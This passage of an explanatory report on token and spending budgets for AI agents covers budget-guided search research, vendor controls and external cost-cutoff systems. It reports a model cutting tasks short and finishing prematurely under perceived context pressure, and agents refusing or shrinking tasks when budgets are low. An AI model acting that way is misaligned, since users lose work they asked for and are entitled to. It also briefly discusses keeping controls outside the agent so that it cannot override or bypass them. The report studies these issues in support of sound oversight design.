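The models usually broke the limits they chose for themselves, but they solved more problems. The message also told them to be concise and commit to an answer, which may have stopped them from rambling. The experiment had no placebo prompt, so some of the gain could come from the longer prompt.

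Models also differed greatly in whether they recognized unanswerable problems. Another test replaced some or all of the problems with unanswerable ones. When all were unanswerable, the best plan was to attempt none. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three quarters of the problems and Qwen 2.5 32B left out 40%. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, which both reason at length before answering, left out fewer than 8%. Across the study, extended reasoning usually helped models solve more problems but didn't consistently improve their plans. It also made answers longer, so they exceeded their allocations more often.

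The study didn't include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may plan better. Among the models it did include, larger ones didn't always plan better. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, planned much worse than the 20B version on programming problems.

### Software that steers by the remaining budget

A designer can also have ordinary software, rather than the model, respond to the budget. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Spend Less, Reason Better* for questions that need several searches. The system keeps a tree of partly finished lines of research. At each step, the software picks a point in the tree, the model takes one action from there, and the same model then rates how much that action helped.

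The model rates the change rather than the overall state, because models tend to overrate their own work. Each rating can raise or lower the value of a line by at most 4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the last action didn't help, the software prompts the model to try something different. If it did help, the software prompts the model to go deeper, or to answer once the value reaches 8.

The remaining budget determines how the software chooses among the lines. If line $i$ has value $V_i$, the software picks it with probability

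$$P(i) = \frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}$$

where $r$ is the share of the budget that remains, counting tool calls or output tokens, whichever is closer to running out. Suppose there are two lines, with values of 8 and 4. With the whole budget left, the software picks the better line two times out of three. With half left it picks that line 80% of the time, and with a quarter left, 94%. It explores early and concentrates on the best line as the budget runs down, without asking the model to notice the budget at all.

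Li and colleagues compared the tree search with running separate attempts until the same budget ran out and taking the most common answer. On four sets of questions, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% correctly using the tree search with a limit of five tool calls. Using separate attempts, it answered 19.4% correctly with the same limit and 33.4% with 20 calls. Qwen3-30B answered 38.6% correctly using the tree search with five calls, but stayed near 29% using separate attempts, whatever the limit.

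Adding the parts one at a time, with GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of 10 calls, shows where the gain came from:

- separate attempts: 26.8%
- a tree, with the next point chosen at random: 21.5%
- a tree guided by the model's ratings: 30.9%
- a tree guided by the ratings and the remaining budget: 38.8%

The tree hurt performance until the software had a way to choose among its branches. The last step added almost 8 points, but it also made the software favor highly rated lines more strongly throughout the run. A fixed preference of the same average strength might have done as well, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

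The tree search also had an advantage at the tightest limits. If tool calls ran out or tokens ran low before the model had answered, the software made it answer from the best line so far, while the separate attempts counted only if they finished. Forcing an answer may explain some of the gap at five calls, and a much simpler program could do the same.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the search will very probably produce an answer. The proof assumes that some line of search makes steady progress by the model's own ratings, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

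Nobody compared the tree search with a budget display, so it is unclear how much is gained by having software respond to the budget instead of showing the model the count. The software also normally keeps searching until the budget is gone, even if the first answer was correct, so someone still has to decide how large the budget should be.

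## Deployed systems: how budgets are set in practice

Companies that sell language models document the controls they have chosen to give customers, and the warnings in that documentation show where the designers expect a control to go wrong. The documentation rarely includes measurements, so it is weak evidence of how well a control works. Companies also have less reason to prevent a model from thinking for too long than customers who pay by the token, because those customers bear the cost.

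Anthropic is a useful example because its controls range from loose guidance to an enforced cap.

### From a number of tokens to a level of effort

Anthropic first let developers set a thinking budget, a number of tokens for the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* recommends starting near the minimum of 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones. The budget is only a target, and Claude may stop well short of it. Software enforces only a separate limit on total output.

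On newer models, Anthropic replaced the thinking budget with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. Models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject a thinking budget with an error message. The line-up in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* shows adaptive thinking as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Developers can still choose an effort level, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as soft guidance:

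| Effort | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| Low | Thinks as little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks |
| Medium | Thinks moderately, and may skip it for simple questions |
| High | Almost always thinks, and thinks deeply about complex tasks |
| Extra high | Always thinks deeply and explores at length |
| Max | Always thinks, with no constraint on depth |

An effort level works rather like a price in Weitzman's model. It raises or lowers the AI model's tendency to think on every task without fixing the amount, and the AI model decides how to divide its thinking among tasks. Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for work that mixes trivial and complex requests, or where the right amount of reasoning varies from step to step. The change of design shows that Anthropic trusts its newer models to judge which requests are complex, but it doesn't show how accurate those judgements are.

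Anthropic acknowledges that a fixed thinking budget is useful when a developer needs predictable response times or precise control over costs, but its newest models no longer accept one.

Developers can also use written instructions to influence how much a model thinks. For example, a program that runs an agent can add "Please think hard before responding" to planning steps and "Answer directly without deliberating" to routine confirmations, so the decision is made partly by ordinary software rather than by the model alone. Anthropic recommends trying the effort setting first, because the effect of such instructions can depend on their exact wording. It also warns that making Claude think less often may lower the quality of its work, and advises developers to compare results with and without the instructions.

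Changing the effort level often during a conversation could cost more than it saves. The setting is part of the text that the model reads, so changing it prevents the provider from reusing its stored version of the conversation. Rereading a 100,000-token conversation with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 4 cents when the stored version is usable and at least 40 cents when it isn't. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep one effort level throughout and to use instructions in the latest message if some steps need more thought than others.

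Google made a similar change. On Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, developers could set a number of thinking tokens, from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls this a soft limit because the actual amount can vary. If a developer set no number, the model controlled how much it thought, up to 8,192 tokens. With Gemini 3, Google introduced thinking levels, which run from minimal to high on most models. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) says that the level controls the maximum depth of the model's thinking. A thinking level is therefore closer to a ceiling than Anthropic's effort setting is, although it doesn't specify a number of tokens.

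OpenAI also offers effort levels, from none to max, but not every model supports all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, rejects requests set to none. OpenAI says that at any level, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and reason more on complex ones.

OpenAI's enforced limit covers everything the model writes in a response, including reasoning that the customer never sees. A model can reach this limit while it is still reasoning, and the customer then pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. OpenAI reports that a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and recommends that developers allow at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output until they know how many their tasks need. Because the range is so wide, a cap low enough to save money on hard problems would often stop the model before it answers, wasting the money spent on reasoning.

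### A countdown for the whole run

Effort levels affect how deeply Claude thinks at each step, but an agent may take hundreds of steps. In March 2026 Anthropic added task budgets, which give Claude a token total for the whole run, including thinking, tool calls, tool results and answers. During the run, Anthropic's servers insert a countdown into the text that Claude reads. The developer's program doesn't receive the countdown, so developers who want to track it have to count tokens themselves.

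Anthropic gives an example in which a developer asks Claude to check some software for security problems, with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Round | What Claude newly reads or writes | Tokens counted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 tokens of thinking and a command that checks for known flaws | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | The 2,800-token result, then 4,000 tokens of thinking and a second command | 6,800 | 88,200 |
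| 3 | The 1,200-token result, then a 6,000-token report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

Claude finishes after using 19,000 tokens of its budget. The developer's program resends the whole record every round, but the countdown includes each piece of text only once. The difference is small in this short run, where the program sends about 20,820 tokens in total, but much larger in a long one. In the earlier example, where the record grows by 1,000 tokens per round, the countdown would fall by about 50,000 tokens over fifty rounds, while the model read 1,275,000. A task budget therefore limits how much new work an agent does, but limits the bill only loosely.

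This way of counting also makes mistakes easy. A developer who replaces the early part of a long record with a summary has to tell the server how much of the budget remains, or the countdown restarts from the full amount. But if the developer reports a reduced budget while still sending the full record, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes earlier than it needs to.

Nothing enforces a task budget, and Claude may exceed it if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing. For a hard cap on cost, Anthropic recommends combining the budget with the enforced limit on output tokens. But that limit applies to each request separately, so the combination doesn't cap the whole run. An agent that makes 50 requests with a limit of 64,000 output tokens each could write 3.2 million tokens.

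Anthropic also warns against setting the budget too low. If a developer allows 20,000 tokens, the smallest permitted budget, for a coding task that would take hours, Claude may refuse the task, do a much smaller version of it, or stop early with a partial result. Developers who see unexpected refusals should raise the budget before they look for other causes. An advisory budget can therefore prevent work that the agent could have done, even though no software enforces the limit. Refusing may still be the right choice if a partial result would be worthless and the developer can't afford a larger budget.

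Anthropic tells developers to choose a budget by first running a representative sample of tasks without one and recording how many tokens each takes. It recommends starting with the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 in 100 runs stay below, and then testing higher and lower figures. If token use followed the exponential distribution in the earlier example, with an average of 50,000 tokens, the starting budget would be about 230,000. A budget that high would interfere with few ordinary runs, much like the high caps recommended by the theory of discretion under a cap to guard against runaway use.

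But the sample measures how much the agent uses, not how much the tasks need, so the budget includes any waste. A generous budget could encourage more waste, since some agents in the EcoAgent-Bench tests used more when they had larger budgets. Controlled tests of budget displays gave mixed results, and none of them used Anthropic's countdown, so they don't settle how well it works.

### When a model misjudges how much room is left

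An agent that paces itself needs an accurate estimate of its remaining budget. When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it found that the model misjudged how much remained of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can work with at once. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) reports Cognition's finding that the model tracked the length of its context and aggressively summarized its work near the end.

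According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. It took shortcuts and finished tasks prematurely when its estimate put it near the limit. Cognition fixed this by enabling a context window of one million tokens but using no more than 200,000 of them, which kept the model far from the limit it perceived and so removed the pressure to rush.

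Cognition changed the model's estimate of its token limit without changing the limit itself. But an agent that overestimates its limit by 800,000 tokens can't prepare for the end of its run, so the surrounding software has to save its work.

Anthropic saw the same behavior, which people nicknamed "context anxiety". Its engineers first replaced the early part of the record with a summary, but found that this wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks. They had to clear the record completely and start a fresh agent with a handover note describing the work so far and the next steps. The behavior was gone when they ran the later Claude Opus 4.5 in the same software. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" from then on.

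These are reports by engineers about their own products and don't include figures for how often the model stopped early. They do show that a correction for one model's misjudgement can become useless with a later model. Anyone who adjusts limits to offset an agent's known bias would have to measure the bias again whenever the model changes.

Switching models can also increase spending. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) opens with a team that switches to a model with a lower price per token and finds a week later that its agent is using 12 times as many tokens on the same task. It then tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 against Sonnet 5, whose tokens cost a third less. At that discount, using 12 times as many tokens would make a task eight times as expensive. A dollar limit would catch such an increase, but a token limit would have to be reset for the new price.

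### A spending cap that pauses the work

In July 2026 Anthropic described an enforced spending cap for Managed Agents, its service for running agents on customers' behalf. The customer sets a maximum in dollars when a session begins. The service adds up the cost of all tokens, including those used by any agents the first one starts. When the total reaches the cap, the session pauses, with its files and record intact. If the customer raises the cap, the agent continues where it stopped.

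Avilla demonstrates this with an agent that researches companies selling software for monitoring computer systems. Its instructions are to keep researching until it is confident that its report is complete, with no limit on how many sources it reads. Avilla deliberately set the cap at 10 cents. The agent reached it in about 14 seconds, after 11 tool calls and before writing any of the report. Avilla then raised the cap to $5. The agent resumed, made many more searches, wrote the report and stopped by itself after spending $1.83.

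The second part of the run is a small example of discretion under a cap. With a final cap of 10 cents, the customer would have paid for the searches and received nothing. But this doesn't show that the agent chose well, because nobody checked whether a 90-cent report would have been just as good.

The first part of the run cost 12 cents, 2 cents over the cap, because the service checks the total only between requests and lets the current request finish. The overshoot can be much larger. Claude Fable 5.2 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one request, which would cost $5.12 at its listed price. A customer with a strict spending limit therefore has to set the cap below that limit.

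Customers also have to set any cap when a session begins, because they can't add one later. They can raise the cap at any time and lower it to any amount above what the session has already spent, but removing it is permanent. The cap covers only the cost of the model's tokens, not anything the agent buys.

When a session pauses, the service can notify another program, which can decide whether to raise the cap. That program faces the same problem as the controllers in Ramp's tests, most of which did little better than chance.

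Docker chose the opposite design for its agents. When a run reaches its budget, it stops for good, and the user has to edit the settings to allow more in future. Docker reasons that people set budgets deliberately, so they shouldn't be able to raise them by answering an on-screen prompt. Delegation theory partly supports this choice, because a cap loses much of its effect if whoever sets it always agrees to raise it. However, the design permanently stops runs that are close to succeeding as well as those that are stuck.

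Docker lets users limit the money, tokens or time that agents use. The time limit counts only the time agents spend working, because a limit that included time when the user was away could stop the next piece of work as soon as it began. If Docker doesn't know a model's price, the model's use adds nothing to the total counted against the money limit. Docker displays a warning in this case, and the user can add the price or set a token limit as well.

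### Stopping a run while it is still going

Many companies limit their AI spending by the month. Microsoft argues that this acts too late to stop a single run from overspending, because the run has already finished by the time the month's total is known. The total also doesn't show which run caused the problem. Even a monthly cap that updated instantly would be a poor safeguard. If a team has a cap of $10,000 a month and one of its agents gets stuck on a task worth $2, the agent could spend 5,000 times that amount before the cap stopped it, along with the team's other agents.

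Microsoft's alternative is a system called TokenOps, which gives each run its own budget and checks the amount spent before every call to a model. It tries to steer a run before it halts it, because halting a run that was going well does the kind of damage that the system is meant to prevent. With a budget of $2, it would work like this:

1. At about $1.60, or 80% of the budget, the software switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it already has.
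2. If the longest possible reply to the next call would exceed the remaining budget, the software limits the length of that reply or halts the run.
3. At $2, the software halts the run and refuses all further calls until a person allows it to resume.

Other rules respond to particular signs of trouble, such as an agent that keeps taking the same action and getting the same result. The software first adds a correction to the agent's instructions, then halts the run if the repetition continues. Microsoft argues that a simple limit on the number of steps is less useful because a legitimate task might take three steps or 30, and a single step can use thousands of tokens.

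The rules are fixed, and no language model helps enforce them. Microsoft explains that "you don't want the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself". This is a reason not to let an agent enforce its own limit, but the agent's forecasts could still be one source of information.

An early version of TokenOps had a bug that let runs exceed their budgets. Two agents worked on the same run, one doing research and the other writing a summary, and each kept its own count of spending, starting at zero. A run with a $2 budget could therefore spend $4 without either agent exceeding its limit. Microsoft's engineers fixed this by having both agents share a single count. Docker's budgets also use a shared count, because an agent could otherwise multiply its allowance by starting more agents.

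Microsoft demonstrated the system by deliberately causing a research agent to keep searching. Its engineers garbled the search tool's results by cutting off text and hiding prices, so the agent could never find what it needed. The software steered the agent and then halted it at the cap. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works on a hopeless task, where stopping is clearly right, but not how often agents keep running like this in ordinary use or how often the rules would halt a run that was about to succeed.

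Microsoft also compared TokenOps with no controls in 27 trials on other tasks. The average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. But the system is designed to keep runs within the cap, and finishing within it doesn't mean that the answers were right. A cheaper model that answers from incomplete research could score very well on this measure. A fairer test would also compare the quality of the work and include a simple cap without steering.

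In *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, similarly recommends that customers set separate limits for each cycle of an agent's loop, each task and each day, and have software check them before every call. A limit per cycle or per task can stop a stuck agent, while a daily limit catches heavy use spread over many tasks. AWS puts the controls outside the agent's loop so that nobody can bypass them by manipulating the agent's instructions.

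AWS also distinguishes slowing agents down from stopping them. When many agents are doing useful work and the day's budget is running low, the software should reduce how often they can call the model, since halting them all would stop good work. If a single agent is looping without progress, the software should cut it off, since slowing it would only delay the waste. AWS sees cost controls and agents' freedom as compatible, and warns against both excessive restrictions and unlimited spending.

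None of these rules measures whether spending another dollar would improve the result. Microsoft wants to set each run's budget by the value of its outcome, such as a resolved support request or a patch that passes its tests, and to stop the run when more spending no longer adds value. This would apply the value of computation, with the calculation done outside the agent. Microsoft has not built this, and says that nobody else has yet made it work in production.
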